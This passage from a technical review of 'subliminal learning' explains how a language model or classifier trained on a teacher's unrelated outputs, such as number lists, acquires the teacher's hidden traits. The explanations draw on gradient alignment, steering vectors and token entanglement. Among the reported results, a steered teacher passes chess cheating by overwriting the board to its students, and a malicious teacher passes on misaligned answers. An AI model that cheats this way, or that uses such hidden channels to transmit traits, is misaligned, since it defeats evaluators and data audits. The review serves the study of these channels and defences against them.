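The experiment is good evidence that transfer depends on the alignment, although the intervention did somewhat more than remove it. Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap on steps where it was positive but left it in where it was negative, so on balance the steps pushed against the trait. This may be partly why the trait loss rose substantially instead of staying level. Removing overlap of both signs would better test whether anything besides first-order alignment contributes. Adam also complicates the test, because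 its rescaling can turn a gradient at right angles to $t$ into a step that has a component along $t$.

The projection is limited as a defence because it requires examples of the trait, which a developer worried about an unknown trait would not have. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which holds the student near its starting behaviour early in training, and found that it weakened the alignment but did not prevent the transfer.

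### From auxiliary outputs to digit outputs

These measurements show that the gradients overlap, but not why. Li and colleagues trace the connection through the network with a tangent kernel that links two kinds of output. Their classifier has 20 auxiliary outputs, which they call ghost outputs, and one hidden layer of 100 units.

Let $g(x)$ be the values of the last hidden layer on input $x$. The class outputs are $z = W_z\,g(x)$ and the auxiliary outputs are $h = W_h\,g(x)$. $W_z$ and $W_h$ have no weights in common, so training on one set of outputs can affect the other only through the shared layers that produce $g$. The kernel for those layers is $K_g(x,x') = J_g(x)\,J_g(x')^\top$, where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$.

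Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit $x_o$. Let $u$ be the direction in which its class outputs should move to reduce the loss, with a positive entry for the correct digit and negative entries for the others. The step changes the shared layers, and this changes the teacher's auxiliary outputs on a noise image $x_u$ by

$$\Delta h = \eta_T\, W_h\, K_g(x_u,x_o)\, W_z^\top u$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate. The student, which still has the starting weights, now takes a step of its own to reproduce $\Delta h$. That step changes the student's shared layers and, through them, its class outputs on the digit:

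$$\Delta z = \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top u, \qquad M = W_z\, K_g(x_o,x_u)\, W_h^\top$$

As in the example with animals and numbers, the kernel acts once in each model. Because both models have the same weights at the start, the outward route is the transpose of the return route, which gives the product $MM^\top$. A matrix of this form is positive semi-definite, meaning that its product with any vector never points against that vector:

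$$u^\top \Delta z = \eta\,\eta_T\, \|M^\top u\|^2 \ge 0$$

The left-hand side is also the first-order change in the log-probability that the student gives the correct digit. That probability therefore cannot fall, to first order, even though the student has never seen the label. The student may still answer wrongly, because the probability may not rise enough to exceed that of another digit.

This part of the argument follows strictly from its assumptions and restates the theorem's result in terms of outputs instead of weights. It also describes the route by which imitation shifts the model's behaviour, so we can predict what happens when part of that route is missing.

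### Cutting the route

Li and colleagues tested the route by changing one condition at a time. Their teacher classified 96.4% of the test digits correctly.

| Condition | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared start, all relevant weights free to change | 75.2% |
| Shared start, both output layers frozen | 73.1% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| Shared start, shared layers frozen | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |

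The student with frozen output layers scored only two points below the ordinary student, so nearly all of its learning must have happened in the shared layers. That gap is small compared with the variation between seeds that Kitkana and Arora saw.

The result with frozen shared layers supports the theory less than it appears to, because it could not have come out differently. If the shared layers cannot change and nothing trains the class outputs, the student gives the same answers to digits as it did before training. Its accuracy is 8.37%, the same as the untrained network's.

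The failure with a different start is more informative, because the network was free to learn and still acquired nothing useful. This agrees with the derivation, in which a different start means that the two routes no longer match and the sign is uncertain. The failure does not show which part of the start has to be shared. Brockers and colleagues found transfer to students with different hidden layers when the output layers matched.

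Blank and colleagues froze all the weights that multiply inputs and let the student change only its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. Accuracy stayed close to 10%. Changing a bias shifts a unit's sum by a fixed amount before any negative result becomes zero, and these shifts do not appear to be enough for transfer in this network. When all the weights could change, transfer worked under plain SGD, the optimizer closest to the one in the theorem.

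### How many outputs, and on which inputs

The matrix $W_h^\top W_h$ appears in the middle of the product $MM^\top$, and its rank cannot exceed the number of auxiliary outputs. Li and colleagues call this limit a bottleneck. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the only auxiliary output is their sum. If the teacher's training raises one unit by 1 and lowers the other by 1 on some noise image, the auxiliary output stays the same and the student learns nothing from that image. A second auxiliary output equal to the difference between the units would register the change.

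The experiments fit this at first sight. As Li and colleagues increased the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 10, accuracy rose steeply, then levelled off at about 83% or below. They infer that digit classification depends on only a few directions in the hidden layer. A simpler reason to expect a plateau near ten is also that the classifier has ten class outputs, so the rank of $MM^\top$ cannot exceed ten however many auxiliary outputs there are.

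The effect also depends partly on the loss. Li and colleagues ran the experiment once with squared error and once with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between softmax probabilities. With one auxiliary output, the softmax always gives a probability of 1, so the divergence is zero and the student gets no training signal. Kitkana and Arora's three auxiliary outputs likewise convey only two independent differences.

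*zroe1's shortform*, a forum post, reports signs of the bottleneck inside a trained student. The number of directions that stood out in the student's final hidden layer, compared with the untrained network, roughly equalled the number of auxiliary outputs it had learned to match. The post calls this observation rough and speculative.

However, the limit applies to a single noise image, and a student trains on many. The same change in the teacher's weights shifts the hidden units differently on different images. In the example above, one unit might shift by 1 and the other by 0 on another image, which would change the single auxiliary output. The contributions add up over images, and a sum of many rank-one matrices can have a high rank.

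Brockers and colleagues found that one auxiliary output was enough for an accuracy of about 83%, given enough noise images, so the number of outputs is not a hard cap on transfer. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through training, accuracy levelled off at about 29% even as they added thousands of auxiliary outputs. The number of images in this experiment equals the batch size times the number of updates, so some of the gain from more images may come from longer training or less noisy gradients.

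Li and colleagues also predict that random noise will produce better students than structured images. They argue that noise activates many directions in the shared layers, whereas structured images activate few and leave the kernel $K_g$ close to zero. Uniform and Gaussian noise did produce the best students. Real MNIST images worked less well, images with shuffled pixels worse still, and a single constant image was among the worst inputs.

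A kernel near zero is an odd explanation for the weaker results with real digits. The relevant kernel connects the training image with a test digit, and two handwritten digits would probably have more gradient overlap than a digit and random noise. Noise might instead cover more of the directions that the teacher changed, or produce larger gradients because its pixel values are larger. Li and colleagues infer the size of the kernel from the accuracy, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

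Blurred noise is not always the best input. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) trained 20 copies of a classifier on separate shares of the MNIST images and had a common student match their outputs on random inputs, repeating the cycle over many rounds. The student matched the class outputs as well as three auxiliary ones, so it had more to learn from than in the standard experiment. With a fully connected network like those above, accuracy was 96.3% with independent random pixels and 95.0% with blurred noise.

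With a convolutional network, whose units respond to small patches of an image, the order reversed. Blurred noise gave 95.1%, while independent pixels averaged 75.6% and varied enormously between runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a larger convolutional network reached 63.0% with blurred noise but stayed below 20% with independent pixels, even with 65,536 inputs. A kernel can easily account for the reversal, since $K_g$ depends on the network as well as the inputs, but these results make it harder to maintain a general rule that the most random input teaches best.

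### What many steps add

The guarantee for $MM^\top$ covers one teacher step on one digit and one student step on one noise image. To extend it, Li and colleagues follow a single digit through a full training run and divide the push on the student's class outputs into three parts. The own-example part comes from the teacher's steps on that digit and keeps the form $MM^\top$. The drift part arises because the gradients change during training, and the interference part comes from the teacher's steps on all other images. They assume that drift and interference behave like zero-mean noise and so cancel out over time while the own-example part accumulates.

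The assumption that interference averages to zero cannot explain the result it was meant to explain, which is the student's accuracy on test digits. The teacher never trained on those digits, so the own-example part is empty for them, and so is the drift part as Li and colleagues define it. Everything the student learns about a test digit must therefore come from interference. If interference averaged to zero, the student would do no better than guessing.

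More plausibly, most of the signal comes from interference. A teacher that trains on thousands of handwritten threes gets better at recognising a new three because their gradients overlap, and the student can benefit from the same overlap. Even for a digit in the training set, only about one in 60,000 of the teacher's training steps comes from that digit. The sign of those steps' contribution is also certain only while the student's error on the digit points in the same direction as the teacher's errors did when it trained on that digit.

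Li and colleagues later attribute the gap between the teacher and their best students, at about 83%, to drift and interference. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that both cancel out. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which deals with language models, states the requirement more carefully. The student moves toward the trait if the accumulated signal is larger than the accumulated remainder, and whether it is larger has to be measured.

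Li and colleagues' measurements agree with those of Kitkana and Arora. Throughout 1,500 steps, the student's class outputs tended to move in a direction that reduced the digit loss, though with a lot of noise. A student with a different initialization showed almost no such movement. Two groups have therefore observed sustained alignment, even though the proposed proof of it fails.

The linear account has a better way of dealing with many steps, which is to calculate $PD$, the projection of the teacher's weight change at which linearized training ends. Zhang and Chen computed this projection for a digit classifier with 128 hidden units, six auxiliary outputs and 102,400 noise images. They then asked how much of the teacher's improvement on digits survives in it:

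$$\chi = \frac{t^\top P D}{t^\top D}$$

Here $t$ is again the gradient of the trait loss, and $\chi$ would be 1 if the projection kept everything in $D$ that matters for digits to first order. $\chi$ was 0.93, and the projection was 97% as long as $D$, compared with 56% in their clothing experiment. The high $\chi$ fits their finding that students in the auxiliary set-up came close to their teachers' accuracy over a wide range of conditions.

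The agreement has a limit. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate so that it moved farther from the shared start, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. A larger change gives the student a clearer signal, but they attribute the fall to the teacher leaving the region where outputs change linearly with the weights.

### From digits to a language model

Li and colleagues then repeated the number-list experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a teacher whose system prompt described a love of cats. They trained a student on up to 10,000 filtered lists and collected 2,000 answers to questions about its favourite animal. The original model named cats in 3.1% of answers, and the student did in 91.1%. A control student, trained on lists the same model generated without the cat prompt, named cats in 2.9%, so training on number lists does not create the preference by itself.

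Li and colleagues worked under conditions that favour transfer. They used LoRA with rank 8, and Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passes between Qwen models most strongly at this rank.

Li and colleagues tested the idea of a broadband probe by changing only the requests that the teacher answered. They removed any answer that mentioned cats.

| Requests to the teacher | Student names the cat |
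|---|---|
| Continue a list of numbers | 90.8% |
| Respond to 5 to 12 random English words | 63.1% |
| Answer a medical question | 34.3% |

The order agrees with their prediction that medical text would transfer the least, but the derivation does not imply that lists of numbers should activate more directions in the model than random English words do. One might expect the reverse, because the lists contain little besides digits and commas. The medical requests came from a pool of only 30 questions, so each question appeared hundreds of times in 10,000 examples. The low figure for medical text could reflect this repetition rather than the subject. A prompt about cats may also alter a factual answer about pneumonia less than it alters a free choice of numbers.

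A further experiment imitates the bottleneck. Qwen's last hidden layer has 3,584 values for each token, and the student had to match the teacher on only $k$ of them, chosen at random. The student named the cat about 6% of the time with $k = 1$, 50% to 63% of the time with $k$ between 2 and 5, and about 88% of the time with $k = 500$. A few values are therefore enough to transfer much of the preference, which suggests that its trace is spread widely across the hidden layer. But the student copied internal values that the teacher computed with the words about cats in its prompt, which is a much more direct channel than the digits in a list.

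Extending the argument from the digit classifier to language models relies on analogy at several steps. The derivation begins with a change in the teacher's weights, but prompting a teacher does not change its weights. The digit classifier uses separate weights for its auxiliary and class outputs, while a language model uses one output layer for both numbers and animal names. Li and colleagues also argue that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens removes the bottleneck, because a large random output matrix passes on all directions about equally. But a trained output matrix is not random, and a student that learns from text sees one sampled token at a time instead of the whole set of outputs.

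Fenoglio and colleagues ran a language-model experiment that is closer to the derivation because their teachers' weights had changed. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the cat, pasta and the maple as their favourite animal, food and tree. They then trained one student on number lists from all three. The student named each favourite 94 to 95 percentage points more often than the original model did, compared with 96 to 98 points for the teachers.

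In a second test, ten copies of a smaller Qwen model learned to solve school mathematics problems and then produced number lists. The student solved 32.2% of such problems, compared with 10.2% for the original model and an average of 58.9% for the teachers. The linear account is consistent with both results, but Fenoglio and colleagues measured behaviour, not gradients, so it is still unclear whether gradient alignment produced them.

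## The single-direction account: the student learns a steering vector

The linear account assumes that the student recovers a change in the teacher's weights, but a system prompt doesn't change those weights. Blank and colleagues replace the weight change in this account with the prompt's steering vector. The student learns nearly the same vector, in a process they call steering vector distillation.

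### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds a vector to it, and the output layer turns the final version into logits. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector to this list at one or more layers, whatever the input.

Blank and colleagues define one vector for the teacher's prompt and another for the student's training:

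$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

Here $h(s,x)$ is the original model's residual stream for request $x$ under system prompt $s$, read at the marker that opens the model's answer. The requests all ask for numbers. The teacher's vector is the average change that the cat prompt makes to the activations, and the student's is the average change that training makes without any cat prompt.

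The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on lists from an unprompted model. Any two prompts may shift the activations in partly the same way, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. Vectors for the same trait still pointed in similar directions, and vectors for different traits were mostly close to orthogonal.

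### Adding and removing the direction

Similar vectors could be a by-product of training rather than the cause of the new preference, so Blank and colleagues added or removed the direction in both the teacher and the student.

| Model that they changed | Direction added, no trait prompt or training | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, while it writes the lists | Students trained on the lists acquire the trait | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
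| Student, while it answers questions | The original model expresses the trait much more often | The student loses over half of the trait |

The last test reset the single component of the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to its value in the original model and left the rest unchanged. The student lost over half the trait, which is substantial because its training had changed thousands of other directions too.

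They also repeated the tests with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. A student trained on this teacher's numbers named the cat 19.2% of the time. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced 58% of this preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. The account is therefore not limited to prompted teachers, although a single fine-tuned teacher is weak evidence.

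In the main tests on Qwen, the researchers took the student's vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer with a strength of 0.6. They took the teacher's vector from layer 23 for one test and from layer 20 for the other, and chose strengths and layers separately for each model. These choices make it easier to show that some vector is sufficient, but they leave open whether a single direction at one place in the network accounts for the whole effect.

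### Predicting which traits transfer

If the student learns the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. For each one, they steered the original Qwen model with the teacher's vector and recorded how often it named the animal, then trained a student in the usual way and recorded the same rate. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of the four transferred.

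The peacock was an exception. Steering often made the model name it, but a student trained for two passes through the data did not acquire the preference. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did, so the vector seems to have predicted the student's eventual preference, but not how quickly the student would acquire it.

A correlation across animals could arise simply because some animals are easy for the model to name under any kind of pressure, which would raise both rates. In a stricter test, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's prompt about one trait changed the student's log-probability for each of 30 traits of the same kind. They subtracted the average for each teacher and each answer, which removes any general tendency of the model to give a particular answer.

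In twelve settings with Qwen, steering the original model with the prompt's average shift predicted the pattern with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. This method matched or beat five other measures in all but one setting. The measures that compared the teacher's digits with numbers linked to a particular answer did much worse.

The student also often acquires a trait close to the teacher's rather than the exact one. A prompt about emerald could raise the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Over 30 combinations of model, trait family and training data, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. This makes sense if the vector points toward a region of related concepts, and it means that a test of the teacher's exact trait can miss much of the change.

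### A prompt in place of a weight change

A steering vector can restore the one-step theorem's guarantee for a prompted teacher. Suppose that the prompt changes the residual stream by about the same amount on every input:

$$h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) \approx h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) + v_{\text{teacher}}$$

We can extend the original model with an adjustable vector $v$ that it adds to the residual stream. The student starts with $v = 0$, and the teacher behaves like a copy with $v = v_{\text{teacher}}$. The two models again differ in an ordinary parameter, so the theorem applies with $D = v_{\text{teacher}}$. This extension is small because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out.

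LoRA can act like a steering vector, even though actual students have no separate vector to train. At rank 1, it adds a matrix $ba^\top$ to the weights, which maps an activation $h$ to $(a^\top h)\,b$, always a multiple of $b$. If $a^\top h$ is about the same for every token, LoRA adds nearly the same vector at each one.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that changes to vectors and matrices together can replicate a prompt's effect on a standard transformer. A matrix change has different effects on different inputs, so a constant vector alone may miss some of what the prompt does, and how much it misses has to be measured. Blank and colleagues did this with number lists from the cat teacher. The original model's loss per token on these lists was 0.727 with neither the prompt nor the vector, and 0.682 with the teacher's vector added at a single token position at the start of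 the answer. The vector therefore closed about 32% of the gap to the loss with the full prompt.

### How number lists can carry a meaningful vector

A vector that makes the model favour cats acts on every request, not only on questions about animals, because the model adds it to the residual stream each time and the later layers process it along with everything else. When the model is writing numbers, the vector slightly changes the logits of the digits. Blank and colleagues distinguish such model-specific effects, which depend on accidents of the network's weights, from the vector's meaningful effects. Filtering the number lists removes any reference to cats but leaves the shifts among digits.

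Suppose the teacher's vector raises the logit of "cat" by 2 on a question about animals and raises the logit of 7 by 0.1 at some point in a list. A student that learns half of the vector will raise the logit of 7 by 0.05 and, as a side effect, the logit of "cat" by 1. The student could also raise the logit of 7 through another vector that has nothing to do with cats. But the teacher's vector produces a different pattern of small shifts in every list, and few other vectors reproduce all of them.

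Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the shifts among digits are accidental. If the shifts reflected learned associations, such as the nine lives of a cat, random noise in the weights should obscure them. Hadley and Gultepe added noise to the weights of two models and used each noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The result fits accidental connections but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish that such connections drive transfer in the unmodified models.

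If this distinction is right, a student should learn a vector even when the vector has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and trained students on the numbers the teachers produced. The students' activations moved along the random vectors too, with a cosine above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. Students also learned vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had little effect on the teacher's ordinary answers, without changing their own style much. Students may therefore learn the vector for raccoons as well as the one for cats, with the two vectors differing only in how they affect the students' answers.

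### Steering the teacher directly

If a vector passes from teacher to student, giving the teacher a vector instead of a prompt should strengthen the transfer. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried this with four models. They trained a vector to make a chosen answer likely, added it to most of the teacher's layers while it wrote numbers, and trained students on 10,000 lists of these numbers. Animal preferences passed to students in all four models, whereas prompted teachers transferred them to a meaningful degree only in Qwen.

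The method also led students to give whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", a higher probability than before, though still a low one. In *Beyond Owls*, a steering vector made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. When the teacher's vector was random, students cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

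Because the researchers know which vector they used to steer the teacher, they can look for it in the student. Morgulis and Hewitt found that training shifted the student's activations along this vector, most strongly around the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

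They then froze the original model and trained only a single vector on the number lists. The trained vector had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's vector. When they added it to the model at increasing strengths, the model often repeated the hidden statement, and another language model could work out the bias from the answers. So the number lists contain enough information to reconstruct the vector quite closely, at least when they were generated using a vector.

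### Why transfer needs so much data

Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use ten thousand lists or more. This may be because a few hundred lists contain too little information about the trait, or because they contain enough but with too much noise. To distinguish these explanations, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, trained a vector on lists from a steered teacher, once using the teacher's full probabilities and once using the sampled digits.

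A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly when full probabilities were used, but recovery was much less accurate with sampled digits, even with tens of thousands of lists. A small dataset therefore contains the information needed to recover the vector, but sampling noise obscures it.

But the first gradients under the two kinds of training were almost identical, and both had a low cosine with the teacher's vector. The linear account explains why. The first step points along $F v_{\text{teacher}}$, where $F$ is the matrix that the derivation for soft targets called $G$, with the vector as the only trainable parameter. $F$ stretches directions that strongly affect the digits and shrinks those that barely affect them, so the first step points away from the teacher's vector even without noise. Later steps gradually correct the distortion. After $t$ steps the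 student's vector is

$$v_t = \left[I-(I-\eta F)^t\right]v_{\text{teacher}} - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}(I-\eta F)^j\,\xi$$

The first term is the recovery formula for the linearized model. The second comes from $\xi$, the average sampling error, which is fixed once the lists have been generated. In a direction that $F$ stretches by a factor $\lambda$, the variance of the second term grows toward $1/(N\lambda)$ as training continues, where $N$ is the number of training tokens.

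Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and the teacher's vector has a component of 0.05 in each of two directions. If $\lambda$ is 1 in the first direction, the error there approaches 0.01, and the component is easy to make out. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 in the second, the error approaches 0.1, twice the size of the component. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take a million tokens. More passes over the same lists increase the error, because the student fits the noise more closely.

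Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off in Qwen. With 500 lists of sampled digits, the student's vector was closest to the teacher's after 100 steps and then moved away. Each time the data doubled, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps. New answers to the same 500 requests helped as much as new requests, as expected if extra data helps by averaging out noise.

Chen and colleagues kept the teacher's vector small so that the linear approximation would hold, and they let the students change only a vector. They leave open whether the same explanation covers prompted teachers and students trained with LoRA.

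### Drift along the trait direction

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reaches a similar conclusion without measuring activations. It first defines a list's preference gap as the list's log-probability under the trait prompt minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. A list with a log-probability of −50 under the owl prompt and an average of −51 under the neutral ones has a gap of 1. The average gap over lists that the owl teacher writes is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the numbers at all.

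The study then measures how far the student's log-probabilities on a fixed set of test answers move in the direction the trait prompt would move them. At the start of training, a list's gap only weakly predicted the movement from one step on that list, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. After 200 steps on groups of lists sorted by gap, a group's average gap correlated with its total movement at 0.77 to 0.85.

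Part of this increase comes from averaging, because the second comparison uses ten group means instead of a thousand single lists. Better evidence that the drift matters comes from an experiment that restricted it. The researchers penalised the student only when it had moved too far along the trait direction. When the teacher had a malicious prompt, the student's share of misaligned answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little effect on its accuracy in the number task.

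The same study suggests that one direction is a simplification, though a few directions account for most of the variation even in a model with billions of weights. After subtracting what all prompts have in common, the three largest directions accounted for 72.5% to 90.3% of the variation in log-probabilities across prompts and lists, depending on the model and trait.

### From numbers to images

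A vector that the model adds on every input should also affect inputs unlike the training data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested this with Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. They trained 56 students on number lists from teachers whose prompts were about animals, colours, patterns, art styles or objects. In 53 of the students, the representations of unrelated images, such as clouds, moved toward those of images that show the teacher's trait.

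Students moved 5.4% of the full distance for animals and colours, and close to zero when their teacher had no trait. To test whether a constant shift could explain this, Amjith and colleagues averaged each student's change over text tokens and added the result to every token in the original model, including image tokens. This moved the original model 211% as far as the student had moved. It overshot partly because training had changed text tokens more than image tokens, so the test shows that the direction is right but not that the student applies it evenly.

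Students also served as the text encoder for Qwen-Image, an image generator. A student that had learned about cats raised the share of cats in the images by 5.3 percentage points, and the constant vector alone raised it by 7.2. Students that had learned colours or art styles made almost no difference. The generator takes the colour of a dress mainly from the token "dress", so a weak shift spread over the whole prompt has little effect on that colour.

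The vector seems to convey the topic more reliably than the attitude. Students whose teacher was prompted to hate cats still named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Some apparently transferred preferences may therefore be tendencies to bring up a subject, as the reader of Cloud and colleagues' post suspected about owls.

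### What one vector leaves out

Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect. Adding it to the original Qwen model produces a weaker cat preference than training does, and removing it from the student leaves some of the preference. The results were also less clear after ten training passes than after two. Their conference abstract describes subliminal learning as "mediated by a single steering vector", while the full paper uses "primarily mediated".

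Hadley and Gultepe raise a more serious objection by comparing students of steered teachers with students of prompted ones. For steered teachers, the average change in the student's activations closely matched the teacher's vector, and the words that change promoted most were "Cats" and "CAT". For prompted teachers, there was little match at any layer, and the promoted words had no clear connection with the animal, even though the students named it at least as often.

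The low match does not directly contradict Blank and colleagues, because Hadley and Gultepe computed their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", not requests for numbers. Their second experiment poses a stronger challenge. They froze the model and trained only a vector, at one middle layer, on the number lists. The vector transferred the preference better than LoRA when the lists came from steered teachers, but failed when they came from prompted teachers. Morgulis and Hewitt also failed to recover a vector from a prompted teacher's lists in preliminary experiments.

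Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests one way to reconcile these findings. A prompt may affect the teacher's data less than a strong steering vector does, and sampling noise could then prevent a student that can change only one layer from learning the vector. Hadley and Gultepe prefer the explanation that a prompt changes the activations and attention at every layer, and the student imitates these changes in detail. In that case, the average shift would capture only part of what the student learns.

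An experiment in *Beyond Owls* supports the same conclusion for a learned skill. A teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network from four input numbers, and a student acquired some of this ability from unrelated text. The researchers then trained a steering vector directly on the task. On inputs from the usual range, the vector explained 39% of the variation in the outputs and the student explained 38%. On inputs outside that range, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

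In letter counting, the best vector gave 48.8% correct answers, compared with 59.8% for the student. The comparison somewhat favours the vector, which was fitted to examples of the task and may have adapted to their range. Even with this advantage, a vector at one layer did not reproduce what the student had learned from unrelated text.

The digit classifier is a clearer exception. Its students failed to learn when training could change only their biases, which amounts to adding a constant shift to each layer. Steering vector distillation therefore does not explain the experiment that best fits the linear account. Blank and colleagues leave that case to future work.

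### How the vector relates to the kernel

To first order, a weight change $\delta$ shifts the activations on input $x$ by $J_h(x)\,\delta$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the activations. This shift generally differs from one input to the next. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the same expansion to turn weight changes into steering vectors, and has to fit a constant vector to the varying shifts over a sample of inputs. We can write

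$$J_h(x)\,\delta = \bar v + r(x)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average shift and $r(x)$ is the remainder on each input. The kernel view puts no limit on the remainder. The single-direction account adds the claim that $\bar v$ does most of the work, and that it points the same way as the average effect of the teacher's prompt.

Both views give the same explanation for why a narrow dataset can have a broad effect. In the earlier calculation with weak overlaps, a student trained on enough examples changed mostly along the one direction that all inputs shared. A steering vector is a natural candidate for this direction, since it enters the computation on every input and thousands of lists can contribute to learning it. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on a cat teacher's numbers, compared with the gradient on ordinary numbers, has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector.

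The added claim helps with the theorem's main weakness, which is that the student can move toward the teacher without any visible change in its preference for owls. If the model already has a direction that strongly promotes owls and also slightly shifts many digits, learning the digits can greatly change its answers about animals. Researchers can check for such a direction by steering the original model before training a student.

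## The data account: which outputs carry the trait

A steering vector describes what changes inside the student, but the student has to learn that change from the tokens in its training data. The data account is an attempt to identify which of those tokens matter and explain why learning to write them would affect an answer about animals.

### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that some tokens become linked during training, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. They call this token entanglement. In their account, a prompt about owls makes "owl" slightly more likely throughout the teacher's text, even inside a list of numbers. This also raises the probability of numbers entangled with "owl", such as 087, so they appear more often in the lists. When the student learns to write 087 more often, "owl" becomes more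 likely too.

Zur and colleagues attribute the link to the size of the last hidden layer, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has tokens. The model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that layer's values with a fixed vector for the token, its output vector. With so few dimensions, the output vectors cannot all be orthogonal. If the vectors for "owl" and 087 point partly the same way, a change in the hidden layer that raises one logit will tend to raise the other.

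However, a shortage of dimensions doesn't force any particular pair to overlap much. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's last hidden layer typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a strong link between an animal and a number would have to come from something the model learned.

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen to love an animal, asked for its favourite, and looked among the unlikely answers for the numbers with the highest probability. They then told the model that it loved the number 23, which raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's lists than in the others.

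### Shuffled numbers and greedy teachers

The signal that carries the trait depends mostly on where the numbers occur. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each list and, separately, across the whole dataset. Every number still appeared as often as before, but transfer fell drastically. If particular numbers carried the trait, changing their order should have had little effect.

The tangent kernel suggests why. For the weights below the output layer, the entry that links 087 in a list $x'$ to "owl" in an answer $x$ is

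$$u_{\text{owl}}^\top\, K_h(x,x')\, u_{087}, \qquad K_h(x,x') = J_h(x)\,J_h(x')^\top$$

where $u$ is a token's output vector and $J_h$ is now the Jacobian of the last hidden layer. The overlap $u_{\text{owl}}^\top u_{087}$ would settle the matter only if $K_h$ were the same multiple of the identity matrix for every pair of inputs. Otherwise, the same number can push the student toward owls in one list and away from them in another.

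Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, used 18 animals and 1,110 numbers to measure how well the similarity of output vectors predicts how strongly a number prompt favours an animal. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 0.11 in the version with 70 billion.

Velmurugan also tested whether the link runs both ways, as entanglement requires. The correlation between the two directions was weakly positive in both Llama models. It was about −0.05 in two small Qwen models, which split numbers into single digits and so have no token for 087. These tests involved no training, so they provide evidence about the proposed link between tokens rather than about transfer itself.

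Zur and colleagues offer a related explanation, logit leakage, in which tens of thousands of sampled numbers reveal the teacher's probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens. When they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing tokens below 5% probability, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens therefore contributed to the effect in that model but did not account for all of it.

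Greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most likely token, is a stronger test because it hides any shift in probability that does not change which token is most likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transfer needs neither logit leakage nor entanglement between fixed pairs of tokens. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen students acquired a preference for cats best under greedy decoding, but acquired a preference for eagles better when the teacher sampled more randomly.

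Output vectors can still carry a trait in some conditions. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) gave a teacher a favourite digit and trained a student on its outputs. Madl then replaced the digit's output vector in the student with vectors that had a chosen amount of overlap with its neighbours. Vectors without overlap showed no sign of the preference, and the logit rose more as the overlap increased (a rank correlation of 0.73). But 36 of the 40 output vectors nearest to that digit belonged to other numbers, and an animal's name is unlikely to have so many numbers near it.

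### Divergence tokens

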